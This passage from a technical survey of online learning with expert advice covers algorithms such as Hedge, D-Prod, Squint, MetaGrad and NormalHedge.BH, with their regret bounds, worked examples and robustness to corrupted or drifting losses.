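The problem has the same structure as deciding when to stop renting skis and buy a pair, without knowing how long the season will last. As in that problem, a random threshold does better, lowering the factor for the expected regret from 2 to e/(e - 1), or about 1.58. Banerjee and colleagues also show that the factor can't be much smaller. When the task is to predict a sequence of bits, every algorithm has some sequence on which its regret is at least 1.43 times the smaller of FTL's regret and the best worst-case regret, in the limit of long games.

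For ten experts and 10,000 rounds, with Hedge as the safe algorithm, g is 107, so SMART's worst-case bound is 216, compared with 525 for FlipFlop. But unlike FlipFlop, SMART requires T in advance to set its threshold. FlipFlop's bound also shrinks when the best expert loses little. Banerjee and colleagues give a version of SMART whose bound shrinks in the same way. It starts with a guess for L_best and doubles the guess when it proves too low. The main term of its bound can reach 20 sqrt(2 L_best ln K), about five times FlipFlop's.

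### Protecting a strategy chosen in advance

Besides FTL, a learner may want to keep up with a fixed baseline, such as an equal split among the experts. On alternating losses of (1,0) and (0,1), the best expert, the worst expert and any fixed split between them all lose T/2. Even-Dar, Kearns and colleagues (2008) point out in *Regret to the best vs. regret to the average* that the standard algorithms lose about sqrt(T) more.

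Hedge can reduce this loss only by learning more slowly. The total mix loss is never more than the average of the experts' total losses, so Hedge's regret to this average is at most D_T, which is at most eta T/8. To keep this bound at 1 or less, eta must be at most 8/T, but then the bound on the regret to the best expert, (ln K)/eta, is at least of order T. Even-Dar and colleagues prove that for every algorithm whose weights depend only on the difference between two experts' total losses, the regret to the best expert times the regret to the average is at least of order T.

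The proof uses two sequences. In the first, expert 1 wins every round. If the learner needs n rounds to raise expert 1's weight from 1/2 to 2/3, its regret is at least n/3, and the weight must jump by at least 1/(6n) in some round. The second sequence brings the experts' total losses to the point of that jump and then alternates the winner, so the learner's regret grows by the size of the jump every two rounds. If n is small compared with T, this adds up to about T/(12n).

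An algorithm can avoid the trade-off by using more than this difference to set its weights. Even-Dar and colleagues' Phased Aggression starts from any algorithm with a known bound R on its regret to the best expert. In phase k, it puts a share 2^(k-1)/R of the weight on a fresh copy of that algorithm and the rest on the baseline. The phase ends when the best expert has gained 2R on the baseline during the phase. The copy is within R of the best expert, so it has gained at least R on the baseline, and the learner has gained at least 2^(k-1). In the next phase, the learner can lose at most 2^k to the baseline. Its gains from the earlier phases total at least 2^k - 1, so its regret to the baseline is never more than 1. Its regret to the best expert is at most 2R (log2 R + 1).

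Their other algorithm, D-Prod, needs no restarts. It treats the baseline as an extra expert with a fixed weight of 1 - eta, and the K real experts share the remaining eta. After each round it multiplies the weight of expert k by

1 + eta (baseline's loss - loss_k).

With eta = sqrt(ln K / T), the regret against the baseline is at most -ln(1 - eta)/eta, which is about 1. The regret against the best expert is at most ln(K/eta)/eta + eta T. The table gives the guarantees for ten experts and 10,000 rounds, with an equal split as the baseline.

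| Algorithm | Regret to the equal split | Regret to the best expert |
|---|---|---|
| Hedge, fixed rate 0.043 | 54 | 107 |
| D-Prod | 1.01 | 580 |
| Phased Aggression, based on Hedge | 1 | 1,660 |

A learner that keeps its regret to the average of the experts small must accept some extra regret to the best expert. Even-Dar and colleagues prove that any algorithm with regret of order sqrt(T) to the best expert has, on some sequence, regret of order sqrt(T) to the average. If an algorithm's regret to the best expert is at most sqrt(T log T)/10, its worst-case regret to the average still grows at least like T^0.02.

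The baseline can itself be a learning algorithm. Sani, Neu and Lazaric's (A,B)-Prod, from 2014, applies the idea of D-Prod to two algorithms, with B as the baseline and A as the only other expert. Its regret exceeds B's by at most a constant and A's by at most a term of order sqrt(T ln T). With FTL as B and Hedge as A, the learner does almost as well as FTL on easy data, and its worst-case regret is larger than Hedge's by a factor of order sqrt(ln T) for a fixed number of experts. The sqrt(T ln T) term applies only to the comparison with Hedge, whose worst-case regret is already of order sqrt(T).

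(A,B)-Prod works only if the learner knows in advance which algorithm to protect. *Learning The Best Expert Efficiently* (2019) shows that swapping the two starting weights can raise the regret from a constant to order sqrt(T). FlipFlop does not require this choice, but it multiplies FTL's regret by a constant, while (A,B)-Prod only adds a constant. *Is Online Linear Optimization Sufficient for Strategic Robustness?* (2026) applies (A,B)-Prod to repeated auctions, with always bidding zero as B. The bidder's regret is then of order sqrt(T ln K) + sqrt(T ln T), and the bidder does worse than always bidding zero by at most a constant.

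### Adding a baseline to both worlds

On random data with one clearly best expert, Phased Aggression leaves its baseline too late. Its budget R is the worst-case regret, which is of order sqrt(T), and it leaves the baseline only after the best expert is ahead of the baseline by 2R. This delay adds regret of order sqrt(T). A budget of order (ln K)/Delta would be right for a suboptimality gap Delta, but the learner doesn't know Delta.

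COMPASS-Hedge, by Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *Learning Safely Without Knowing the World*, learns the budget. It mixes the baseline with a Hedge algorithm whose rate falls like 1/sqrt(t), as Phased Aggression would, but it starts with a small budget and doubles it whenever the observed regret exceeds it. On random losses with a clear best expert, the budget stops growing at a level that depends on Delta. On hostile losses, it grows to about sqrt(T). Without knowing T or Delta, the algorithm guarantees

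- regret of order (log T)^2 to the baseline, on any losses,
- regret of order sqrt(T ln K) (log T)^2 to the best expert on adversarial losses, and
- regret of order (ln K) (log T)^2 / Delta on independent random losses with a unique best expert.

Decreasing Hedge achieves the last two bounds without the squared logarithms, but it can fall behind a baseline by order sqrt(T). The logarithms matter in practice. For ten experts, even with a constant factor of 1, the adversarial bound exceeds T until about 24,000 rounds have passed. The lower bound of Even-Dar and colleagues shows that some overhead is necessary, but not that it must be this large.

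The adversarial guarantee also needs an assumption if the opponent reacts to the learner's play. The budget depends on observed regret, so a strong enough reaction could distort the doubling. Hu and colleagues therefore limit how much an expert's expected loss in any one round can depend on the entire earlier history, and require these limits to sum to at most order sqrt(n) over any n consecutive rounds. Losses fixed in advance satisfy this condition.

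*Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* later extended the method to problems in which the learner picks a combination of items, such as the roads on a route, and sees only the losses of the items it picked. Its algorithm, DUET, has regret of order log T to the baseline. This guarantee requires the baseline to use every item with positive probability, because otherwise finding out how good the unused items are would add too much regret. Without that condition, logarithmic regret to the baseline can force regret of order T/log T to the best combination.

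## Can one algorithm use many learning rates at once?

Yes, an algorithm can give every expert its own learning rate, or average its weights over a range of rates, with a little extra regret. The learner then has a separate regret bound for each expert, which is small whenever the learner's loss has stayed close to that expert's. AdaHedge uses one rate at a time, and its bound is the same for every expert.

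### Why each expert needs its own rate

Write r_k for the learner's loss in a round minus the loss of expert k. Over T rounds, these differences add up to R_k, the learner's regret to expert k. Let V_k be the sum of their squares. The goal is a bound of the form

R_k <= 2 sqrt(V_k ln K) + (smaller terms), for every expert k at once.

AdaHedge's bound has the same form, but it contains V_T, the variance of the losses under the learner's weights, which is the same for all experts. Gaillard, Stoltz and van Erven (2014) object in *A Second-order Bound with Excess Losses* that such a bound doesn't reflect how much harder it is to compete with some experts than with others. V_k is specific to expert k, and it almost stops growing once the learner has nearly all its weight on that expert, because r_k is then close to zero.

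With a fixed learning rate eta, the natural bound on the regret against expert k is (ln K)/eta + eta V_k, which is smallest when eta = sqrt(ln K / V_k). With K = 10 experts, the best rate is 0.152 for an expert with V_k = 100 and 0.030 for one with V_k = 2,500, giving bounds of 30 and 152. Swapping the two rates raises the bounds to 79 and 395.

The difficulty first came up with a slightly different bound, which has the sum of expert k's squared losses in place of V_k. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues proved it for a fixed rate in 2007, but nobody knew how to tune the rate. The rate has to suit the expert that is best at the end, and the current best expert may change from one with large squared losses to one with small ones, so the right rate can rise as well as fall. The doubling trick and similar methods can't handle this because they need a quantity that never decreases. Gaillard and colleagues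 call this the problem of "impossible tunings", and were surprised to find that it does not arise for V_k.

### One rate per expert

Their basic algorithm, ML-Prod, keeps a number u_k for each expert, starting at 1/K, and gives expert k a weight proportional to eta_k u_k. After each round it multiplies u_k by

1 + eta_k r_k.

(D-Prod, from the previous section, has the same form, with a baseline's loss in place of the learner's own.)

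Suppose two experts have learning rates 0.5 and 0.1, and u_k is 0.5 for both. The weights are 0.833 and 0.167. If the losses are 1 and 0, the learner loses 0.833, so r_k is -0.167 for expert 1 and 0.833 for expert 2. The new values of u_k are 0.458 and 0.542, which still sum to 1.

They always do. The sum of the u_k changes by the sum of eta_k u_k r_k, which is proportional to the weighted average of the r_k. That average is zero, because the learner's loss is itself the weighted average of the experts' losses. No u_k can therefore exceed 1. Since ln(1 + z) >= z - z^2 for z >= -1/2,

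0 >= ln u_k >= -ln K + eta_k R_k - eta_k^2 V_k,

and dividing by eta_k gives

R_k <= (ln K)/eta_k + eta_k V_k

for every expert and any rates up to 1/2.

The learner doesn't know V_k in advance, and restarting whenever one of the K sums had doubled would multiply the bound by a factor of order sqrt(K ln T). Adapt-ML-Prod instead lowers each rate separately:

eta_k = min{1/2, sqrt(ln K / (1 + V_k so far))}.

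When an expert's rate falls from eta to eta', the algorithm raises u_k to the power eta'/eta, as if the lower rate had applied from the start. These powers differ between experts, so the u_k no longer add up to exactly 1. Gaillard and colleagues show that their sum grows slowly enough to add only a term of order ln ln T. The final bound is

R_k <= (C / sqrt(ln K)) sqrt(1 + V_k) + 2C,

where C = 3 ln K + ln(1 + (K/(2e))(1 + ln(T + 1))).

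For ten experts and 10,000 rounds, the bound is 6.5 sqrt(1 + V_k) + 19.8. The proof's factor of 6.5 is about twice the ideal factor, 2 sqrt(ln K), which is 3.0.

They also give a simpler method, ML-Poly, which uses no exponentials. Its weights are proportional to eta_k R_k for experts with positive R_k and zero for the others, with eta_k = 1/(1 + V_k so far). The regret is at most

sqrt(K (1 + ln(1 + T)) (1 + V_k)).

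For ten experts and 10,000 rounds, the factor in front of sqrt(1 + V_k) is 10.1, not much worse than Adapt-ML-Prod's. For a thousand experts it is 101, compared with 10.8 for Adapt-ML-Prod.

### Experts that are sometimes silent

Suppose one of the ten experts is a snowfall model that makes forecasts on only 100 of 10,000 days. A fair comparison with it covers only those 100 days. Gaillard and colleagues let each expert report a confidence I_k between 0 and 1 in every round, and define the regret to expert k as the sum of I_k r_k over all rounds.

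A simple change to the losses reduces this problem to the ordinary one. The learner runs a standard algorithm on the modified losses

I_k loss_k + (1 - I_k) h_t,

so a silent expert gets the learner's own loss. To form its actual weights, the learner multiplies the algorithm's weights by the confidences and rescales them to add up to one. The regret on the modified losses then equals the confidence regret exactly, and V_k becomes the sum of I_k^2 r_k^2.

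For the snowfall model, V_k is therefore at most 100, and the ideal bound is about 30. Adapt-ML-Prod's proven bound is 85, only slightly below the trivial bound of 100. A bound based on V_T also counts the days on which only the other experts disagree. With AdaHedge as the standard algorithm, this bound can reach 157, which is worse than the trivial bound.

### Competing with the best single rate

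*Learning the Learning Rate for Prediction with Expert Advice*, by Koolen, van Erven and Grünwald, appeared in the same year and instead aims to compete with Hedge run at whichever fixed rate turns out best on the data. Most adaptive methods choose the rate that minimises an upper bound on the regret, so any slack in the bound makes the rate too low. In practice, a rate well above the theoretical one often does better.

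The best rate is hard to find because regret can have a hump as a function of the rate, as the previous section's experiments showed, so a learner who adjusts the rate in small steps may get stuck on the wrong side. The 2014 method works with a grid of rates, from very cautious ones to values much higher than earlier guarantees allowed, and its running time does not depend on the size of the grid. Its regret is at most that of Hedge at the best rate in the grid, times a factor that is polylogarithmic in K and in the inverse of the rate. Because this factor multiplies the regret, the guarantee is most useful when some rate has very low regret. The guarantee also compares the learner with Hedge at one rate shared by all experts, so it does not replace a bound in V_k.

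### Squint averages over the rates

Squint, which Koolen and van Erven published in 2015, needs no rate for each expert. Its weights are averages over all rates between 0 and 1/2:

w_k proportional to the integral from 0 to 1/2 of exp(eta R_k - eta^2 V_k) d eta.

With a fixed rate eta, the logarithm of ML-Prod's u_k is close to eta R_k - eta^2 V_k, up to a constant. Squint in effect runs every rate at once, weighting them by a prior density proportional to 1/eta. The extra factor eta in ML-Prod's weights cancels the 1/eta in this density.

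The expression inside the integral is largest at eta = R_k/(2 V_k), so the average favours the rate that suits each expert. Suppose two experts have both lost 30 less than the learner, and V_k is 100 for one and 900 for the other. Hedge gives them equal weight because their total losses are equal. Squint gives the expert with V_k = 100 about 29 times as much weight, since a lead of 30 is much less likely to be luck when the round-by-round differences are small.

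Luo (2026), in *A Short Note on a Variant of the Squint Algorithm*, gives a compact version of the proof. Define the potential of expert k as

Phi(R_k, V_k) = integral from 0 to 1/2 of (exp(eta R_k - eta^2 V_k) - 1)/eta d eta.

Squint's weights are proportional to the derivative of Phi with respect to R_k. By the inequality exp(z - z^2) <= 1 + z, a round raises an expert's potential by at most r_k times this derivative. The weighted average of the r_k is zero, so these amounts cancel over the experts, and the total potential never rises above its starting value of zero. An expert with a large R_k and a small V_k would have an enormous potential. The other experts could not offset it, because their potentials never fall below about -ln T. The result is

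R_k <= sqrt(2 V_k) (1 + sqrt(2 ln(K (1/2 + ln(T + 1))))) + 5 ln(1 + K (1 + 2 ln(T + 1))).

For ten experts and 10,000 rounds, this is 5.7 sqrt(V_k) + 26.4, close to the bound for Adapt-ML-Prod.

Squint also works with unequal starting weights pi_k, and even with infinitely many experts. Its general bound has 1/pi_k in place of K. With pi_k = 1/(k(k + 1)), for example, ln(1/pi_k) is 13.8 for the thousandth expert. Koolen and colleagues point out that Follow-the-Leader can fail completely with infinitely many experts, even on random data that meet the Bernstein condition, because at any time some poor expert has been lucky in every round so far, and the learner follows it.

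### MetaGrad does the same for convex optimisation

In online convex optimisation, the learner picks a point w from a convex set, such as the parameters of a model. It then sees a convex loss function and pays its value at w. The regret compares the learner with any fixed point u. Each possible u plays the part of an expert, and V_u is the sum over rounds of

((w - u) · g)^2,

where g is the gradient of the loss function at w. The ideal rate is about 1/sqrt(V_u), and the learner cannot know it because u is known only at the end.

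van Erven and Koolen (2016), in *MetaGrad*, run several copies of a learning algorithm side by side, each with its own rate. If the learner scales the losses so that (w - u) · g never exceeds 1 in size, the rates are 1/5, 1/10, 1/20 and so on. The grid needs about (1/2) log2 T rates, so 16 are enough for a billion rounds. The copy with rate eta looks for a point u that minimises the sum of

-eta (w - u) · g + eta^2 ((w - u) · g)^2,

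which is Squint's exponent with the sign reversed. A master algorithm weights each copy by the exponential of minus its total on this measure, multiplies by eta, and plays the weighted average of the copies' points. The master compares the rates by their results on the data. Slack in the regret proof therefore never affects the choice of rate.

For d parameters, the regret to every point u is at most of order

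sqrt(V_u d ln T) + d ln T,

and also at most of order sqrt(T ln ln T). Van Erven and Koolen tested the method on the function |u - 1/4|, the same in every round, and on |u - x_t| with x_t equal to 1/2 or -1/2 at random, with unequal probabilities. Neither function has any curvature, which earlier methods needed for logarithmic regret. Over 100,000 rounds, MetaGrad's regret grew only logarithmically in both cases, while that of AdaGrad, a widely used adaptive gradient method, grew like sqrt(T). Both problems have a single parameter, and van Erven and Koolen warn against extending the comparison to many. AdaGrad has a separate rate for every parameter, while MetaGrad's copies share theirs between parameters.

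The main drawback is computation time. Each copy takes time of order d^2 per round, and projecting a point back into the allowed set can take time of order d^3. A faster version, which treats the parameters separately, takes time of order d but has a weaker bound.

### From second-order bounds to fast rates

All these bounds have the form

R_k <= sqrt(V_k K_T) + K_T,

where K_T is a complexity term. For Adapt-ML-Prod and Squint, K_T is of order ln K + ln ln T, and for MetaGrad it is of order d ln T. Koolen and colleagues proved that a bound of this form leads to fast rates on random data, whatever algorithm it belongs to. The learner need not know that the data are random or how easy they are.

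The proof for pseudo-regret is short. As before, x_k is the excess loss of expert k over expert b, the one with the smallest expected loss. In each round, r_b is the weighted average of the x_k. The square of an average is at most the average of the squares, so r_b^2 is at most the sum of w_k x_k^2. Under the Bernstein condition, E[x_k^2] <= B E[x_k]^kappa, and since z^kappa is concave, the expectations given the past satisfy

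E[r_b^2] <= B E[r_b]^kappa.

Summing over T rounds and using concavity once more gives

E[V_b] <= B T^(1-kappa) P_T^kappa,

where P_T is the pseudo-regret. Putting this into the regret bound, and using the concavity of the square root, yields

P_T <= sqrt(B K_T T^(1-kappa) P_T^kappa) + K_T.

Either P_T is at most 2 K_T, or the square root makes up at least half of P_T. In the second case, squaring and collecting the powers of P_T gives

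P_T <= (4 B K_T)^(1/(2-kappa)) T^((1-kappa)/(2-kappa)).

| kappa | Power of T | Power of 4 B K_T | Factor from T at 10,000 rounds | Factor from T at 1,000,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 1/2 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 22 | 100 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At kappa = 1, only the slowly growing K_T remains. Results on classification from a fixed sample suggest that these powers of T cannot be improved in general.

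A bound on expected regret still allows occasional runs with very high regret. Koolen and colleagues therefore prove that the same rate holds with probability at least 1 - p if K_T is replaced by K_T + ln(1/p). They rewrite the Bernstein condition as a family of linear inequalities between x_k^2 and x_k, and show that for bounded losses these also hold for exponential moments. Exponential moments multiply from round to round, which makes it possible to bound the regret of a single run with high probability.

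The variance under the learner's weights is also at most the sum of w_k x_k^2, so the same steps apply to AdaHedge's bound, and the theorem is not a reason to prefer these methods to AdaHedge. For ten experts, kappa = 1/2, B = 1 and a million rounds, AdaHedge's pseudo-regret is at most about 450, while Squint's bound gives about 1,100 because its constants are larger. For comparison, sqrt(T ln K) is 1,517. Using many rates adds a separate guarantee for each expert, which extends to silent experts and infinite sets of experts.

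### The impossible tuning, up to a logarithm

Chen, Luo and Wei (2021), in *Impossible Tuning Made Possible*, returned to the original problem, with the expert's squared losses in the bound. Their algorithm achieves, for every expert k at once, a regret of order

sqrt(ln(KT) × (sum over t of loss_k^2)) + ln(KT).

The factor ln(KT) replaces ln K. With ten experts and 10,000 rounds, it is 11.5 instead of 2.3, which makes the main term about 2.2 times as large.

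Each expert has the rate

eta_k = min{1/64, sqrt(ln(KT) / (sum of its squared losses so far))}.

The algorithm is a form of mirror descent, which chooses each round's weights by balancing the latest losses against the distance from the previous weights. The distance comes from an entropy in which expert k's term is divided by eta_k, so experts with a high rate can gain or lose weight more easily. Before the update, the algorithm adds a correction of 32 eta_k loss_k^2 to expert k's loss. It also keeps every weight at or above 1/(KT). The new weights have no closed-form formula, so the algorithm finds them by a line search.

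Lowering the rate of expert k adds a term to the regret bound that is proportional to

w_k (1/eta_new - 1/eta_old).

By the definition of the rates, this is at most about eta_k w_k loss_k^2 / ln(KT). The correction term also contributes -16 eta_k w_k loss_k^2 to the bound in each round, which more than offsets the added term. Earlier analyses lacked this negative term or dropped it.

The method also accepts a guess m_k for each loss, and the bound then contains the squares of loss_k - m_k. Different guesses give different guarantees:

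| Guess m_k | What the bound contains |
|---|---|
| 0 | expert k's squared losses |
| the learner's own loss | V_k, as for Adapt-ML-Prod |
| the loss of expert 1 | the squared differences from expert 1 |
| expert k's loss in the previous round | how much expert k's loss changes between rounds |
| expert k's average loss so far | the variance of expert k's loss over time |

The learner does not know the guesses in the second and third rows when it chooses its weights. It can still use them, because adding the same number to every expert's loss does not change the weights. With the third guess, the regret to expert 1 is only of order ln(KT), so expert 1 acts as a protected baseline, as in (A,B)-Prod.

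### Regret to the best fraction of experts

When many experts are nearly as good as the best one, ln K overstates the difficulty. The quantile regret for a fraction eps is the regret relative to the expert ranked eps K from the top, and its bound has ln(1/eps) in place of ln K. If the learner has a million experts and aims to match the best 1%, ln(1/eps) is 4.6, while ln K is 13.8. A good quantile bound holds for all eps at once, since the learner cannot know in advance how many experts will be good.

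NormalHedge, the 2009 algorithm from the previous section's experiments, has a quantile regret of order sqrt(T ln(1/eps)). An expert with positive regret R_k gets a weight proportional to

R_k exp(R_k^2 / (2c)),

and an expert with negative regret gets none. The algorithm resets the scale c after every round so that the average of the exponentials equals e. Squint's bound is also a quantile bound, with 1/eps in place of K and the V_k of the expert at that rank.

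In 2016, Yoav Freund, one of NormalHedge's designers, asked whether an algorithm could have a regret of order

sqrt(V_T ln(1/eps))

for all eps at once, where V_T is the variance under the learner's own weights, as in AdaHedge's bound. He conjectured that NormalHedge did. Marinov and Zimmert (2021), in *The Pareto Frontier of model selection for general Contextual Bandits*, proved that no algorithm does, even if the bound allows an extra T^alpha on top of V_T for some alpha below 1.

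Their proof uses a problem in which the learner sees less. A baseline strategy always loses 1/2 - d/4. Each of k other strategies loses 1/2 on average, except that one of them may lose only 1/2 - d/2. The learner sees the losses of all k only when it follows one of them. If none of the k is better, each time the learner follows one it loses d/4 more on average than it would with the baseline.

Marinov and Zimmert show that detecting whether a better strategy exists takes about (ln k)/d^2 looks, as many as identifying it. A learner who must keep its regret to the baseline below R can take only about 4R/d looks. If d is smaller than about (ln k)/R, the learner will often miss the better strategy and lose d/4 in almost every round. Its regret to the better strategy is then of order T (ln k)/R. The product of the two regrets is therefore at least of order T ln k, as long as neither regret reaches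 order T.

An algorithm of the kind Freund asked for would break this limit. Suppose it runs on 2k experts, k of which are copies of the baseline. The quantile bound with eps = 1/2 limits the regret to the baseline, and the bound with eps = 1/(2k) limits the regret to every other strategy. The learner explores in a fraction 1/sqrt(T) of the rounds and gives the algorithm rescaled estimates of the losses the learner does not see. These estimates have such low variance under the played weights that the regret is of order sqrt(T) to the baseline and sqrt(T ln k) to the other strategies, so the product is only of order T sqrt(ln k).

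### Weighting the variance by curvature

The impossibility depends on which weights define the variance. Freund, Harvey and colleagues (2026), in *A second order regret bound for NormalHedge*, show that a variant of NormalHedge has a bound close to the one Freund asked for, with different weights in the variance. Their algorithm, NormalHedge.BH, gives every expert the potential

phi(R_k, s) = s^(-1/2) exp(R_k^2 / (2s)),

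counting a negative R_k as zero. The number s is an internal clock that replaces the count of rounds. The learner's weights are proportional to the slope of phi in R_k. After each round, the algorithm advances the clock by just enough to bring the total potential back to its previous value.

The choice of weights cancels the first-order effect of the round on the total potential, as in Squint. The second-order effect remains. It raises expert k's potential by about half its curvature times r_k^2. The potential satisfies the backward heat equation, which means that it falls, per unit of clock time, by half its curvature. To balance the two, the clock must advance by about

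the sum over k of q_k r_k^2, with q_k proportional to the curvature of phi at R_k.

The clock thus measures a variance whose weights q_k follow from the potential. Hedge's potential is exponential, so its slope and curvature are proportional and q_k equals w_k. For NormalHedge.BH, q_k and w_k differ most for experts with no positive regret, which have zero weight in the learner's mixture but still count in the variance.

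If V_q is the sum of these variances, the quantile regret is at most

sqrt((s_0 + 2 V_q) (ln(s_0 + 2 V_q) + 2 ln(1/eps))), with s_0 = max{512 e^2 ln K, 1}

for losses between 0 and 1. The starting value s_0 keeps the rounds small relative to the clock. It is 8,711 for ten experts, so the bound is at least 345 even if the variance is zero. Freund and colleagues report that they have since removed the logarithm of V_q, which leaves a bound of order sqrt((V_q + ln K) ln(1/eps)). They also have a lower bound that matches it up to constants.

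Luo's note applies the same change to Squint. All experts share one variance, weighted by the curvature of Squint's potential after the round. The weights and the new variance depend on each other, so the algorithm solves for both with a line search. The bound is the same as Squint's, with the shared variance in place of V_k. It has no large starting value, but it keeps the ln ln T term.

The next table gives bounds on regret to the best expert for ten experts and 10,000 rounds. For NormalHedge.BH, it uses the first published bound.

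| Algorithm | Variance in the bound | Bound if it is 100 | Bound if it is 2,500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdaHedge | under the learner's weights | 35 | 157 |
| Adapt-ML-Prod | V_k of the best expert | 85 | 346 |
| Squint | V_k of the best expert | 83 | 311 |
| Luo's variant of Squint | under curvature weights | 83 | 311 |
| NormalHedge.BH | under curvature weights | 349 | 440 |

On the same data, one of these variances can be far larger than another. Suppose one expert always loses 0 and the others always lose 1. After the first round, NormalHedge.BH has all its weight on the good expert, and the variance under its own weights stops growing. V_q keeps growing in proportion to T, because the bad experts still have curvature. Freund and colleagues fix this with a refined variance that ignores an expert until its regret becomes positive. In another example, two experts take turns being right while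 many others always match the learner's loss. Those others take up most of the curvature weight, so V_q is much smaller than the variance under the learner's weights.

Another experiment compares the regret of NormalHedge.BH and Squint over 60 rounds. Expert 1 does better for 20 rounds and then loses 1 in every round, while expert 2 loses nothing from then on and catches up in round 25. With one copy of each expert, both algorithms switch to expert 2, NormalHedge.BH somewhat sooner. With 100 copies of expert 1 and one of expert 2, NormalHedge.BH behaves almost exactly as before and ends with a regret below 1. Squint starts with 100/101 of its prior on the copies, so it switches later and has much higher regret. The experiment uses a single sequence, built to show the effect of duplicates.

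A bound this simple seems to require the change of weights. In October 2026, Haipeng Luo and Mengxiao Zhang sent Freund and colleagues a proof that no algorithm can achieve a bound of order sqrt((V_T + ln K) ln(1/eps)), where V_T is the variance under the algorithm's own weights. It is still not known whether NormalHedge.BH needs the ln K next to V_q.

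## What if the losses are corrupted, drifting or without a known range?

Hedge tolerates moderate corruption, drift and uncertainty about the range. If an adversary alters random losses by a total of C, the regret of decreasing Hedge and AdaHedge on the altered losses grows only as the square root of C. If several experts take turns being best, decreasing Hedge's regret returns to its worst-case rate, and a different regulariser does better. AdaHedge does not need to know the range in advance, but its guarantee becomes weak when rare losses can be enormous.

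### A lead that grows steadily

Decreasing Hedge gets its fast rate on independent losses because the best expert pulls ahead at a steady pace. One can assume the steady pace directly and leave probability out. Losses are adversarial with a gap if there are an expert b, a number Delta > 0 and a round tau such that

L_k - L_b >= Delta t for every other expert k and every t >= tau.

Before round tau the losses may do anything. Mourtada and Gaïffas prove a bound for every version of Hedge whose rate is at least c_0 sqrt(ln K / t) and whose worst-case regret is at most c_1 sqrt(T ln K). With three or more experts, its regret is at most

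c_1 sqrt(tau ln K) + ((c_1 + 2.83/c_0) ln K + (2.83/c_0) ln(1/Delta) + 16/c_0^2) / Delta.

Decreasing Hedge has c_0 = 2 and c_1 = 1. For ten experts, a gap of 0.1 and tau = 1,000, the bound is 48 + 128 = 176, however long the game lasts. AdaHedge also qualifies, because its D_T is at most sqrt(T ln K)/2 + 1, which keeps its rate above 0.68 sqrt(ln K / t).

The proof has the same two phases as the one for independent losses, with a slightly longer first phase.

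The theorem also applies to random losses whose distribution changes between rounds, even in response to the past, as long as expert b's expected loss is always at least Delta below every other expert's. The pseudo-regret is then of order (ln K + ln(1/Delta))/Delta, and Bilodeau and colleagues later removed the ln(1/Delta) term. Mourtada and Gaïffas also bound the regret of a single run. With ten experts and Delta = 0.1, decreasing Hedge's regret stays below 396 with probability at least 95%.

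### When someone tampers with the losses

Amir and colleagues start from independent losses with a gap Delta and add an adversary, who sees each loss vector and may replace it with any other vector of numbers between 0 and 1. The learner observes only the altered losses. The corruption in a round is the largest change to any expert's loss, and C is the total over the game, which the learner does not know. Their example is a recommendation system whose click data include malicious users. The operator cares about the genuine users, so Amir and colleagues measure pseudo-regret on the clean losses. They prove that decreasing Hedge has a pseudo-regret of order

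(ln K)/Delta + C.

For a learner who knows Delta, the proof takes a few lines. Hedge with a fixed rate eta has a regret on the altered losses of at most

(ln K)/eta + eta (sum over t and k of w_k x_k^2),

where x_k is the altered excess loss of expert k over the best expert. Every x_k^2 is at most 1, and 1 is at most mu_k/Delta, where mu_k is the clean expected excess loss of expert k. No tampering can break this inequality, so the expected sum is at most P_T/Delta, where P_T is the clean pseudo-regret. Moving from altered to clean losses costs at most 2C. With eta = Delta/2,

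P_T <= 2 (ln K)/Delta + 2C + P_T/2,

and therefore P_T is at most 4 (ln K)/Delta + 4C. For ten experts, a gap of 0.1 and C = 50, that is 292. When the learner does not know Delta and uses a decreasing rate, the same idea gives constants of 1,744 and 32, so that theorem establishes the order of growth and little about the actual size.

No learner can avoid regret of order C. Suppose that, before corruption, one of two experts always loses 0 and the other always loses 1, and the adversary sets every loss to 0 for the first C rounds. The learner cannot tell the experts apart in those rounds, so its expected pseudo-regret is at least C/2.

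Robustness also depends on how the learner applies a falling rate. Decreasing Hedge multiplies the total losses by the current rate, while the variant based on online mirror descent multiplies each loss by the rate at the time it arrived. The two methods are the same when the rate is fixed, but when it falls, mirror descent keeps giving the earliest losses the most influence.

Suppose two experts have expected losses of 0.45 and 0.55, but for the first 100 rounds an adversary makes the better one lose 1 and the worse one lose 0. Under decreasing Hedge, the worse expert then has a lead of 100, and that lead shrinks by about 0.1 per round. The better expert catches up around round 1,100, when the regret is about 110. Under mirror descent with a rate proportional to 1/sqrt(t), it catches up around round 12,100, when the regret is about 1,210. Amir and colleagues prove that mirror descent's regret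 on this example is at least of order C/Delta, unless it is exponentially large in sqrt(C). In their simulations, mirror descent did better than decreasing Hedge without corruption and much worse with it.

### Counting the altered losses instead

The clean losses are the right measure if corruption affects only the learner's records. But if a faulty sensor spoils an expert's forecast, a learner who follows that expert suffers the error, so the altered losses are the right measure. *On Optimal Robustness to Adversarial Corruption in Online Decision Problems* (Ito, 2021) measures regret on the altered losses and finds a much weaker dependence on the amount of corruption, C.

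His analysis covers any self-bounded environment, a notion that Zimmert and Seldin introduced for bandit problems. An environment is self-bounded if there are an expert b, a gap Delta and a number C such that every algorithm's pseudo-regret satisfies

P_T >= Delta Q_T - C, where Q_T = E[sum over t of (1 - w_b)].

Q_T is the expected total weight that the learner places on experts other than b. For independent losses with a gap, each unit of this weight adds at least Delta to the expected regret, so the condition holds with C = 0. For corrupted losses, it holds with C at most twice the total corruption. Any losses between 0 and 1 satisfy it once C reaches 2T, so the definition covers everything from stochastic to adversarial losses.

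A second-order bound makes short work of this condition. The variance of the losses under the learner's weights is at most 1 - w_b, because measuring from expert b's loss leaves only the other experts to contribute. The expectation of V_T is therefore at most Q_T, which is at most (P_T + C)/Delta. AdaHedge's variance bound then gives

P_T <= 2 sqrt((P_T + C) (ln K)/Delta) + (4/3) ln K + 2,

and solving for P_T yields a bound of order

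(ln K)/Delta + sqrt(C (ln K)/Delta).

For ten experts and a gap of 0.1, the bound is 102 when C = 0, 160 when C = 100 and 359 when C = 1,000. Ito proves a bound of this order for all algorithms with suitable second-order guarantees, and gives a separate proof for decreasing Hedge.

The square root is the best possible. An adversary with budget C can shrink the gap from Delta to sqrt(Delta (ln K)/C) for the first C/Delta rounds, which keeps the learner from identifying the best expert in that time. With ten experts, a gap of 0.1 and C = 100, the gap falls to 0.048 for 1,000 rounds, and a learner who follows a wrong expert throughout has a regret of 48. Ito shows that every algorithm has at least a constant fraction of this regret on some such problem.

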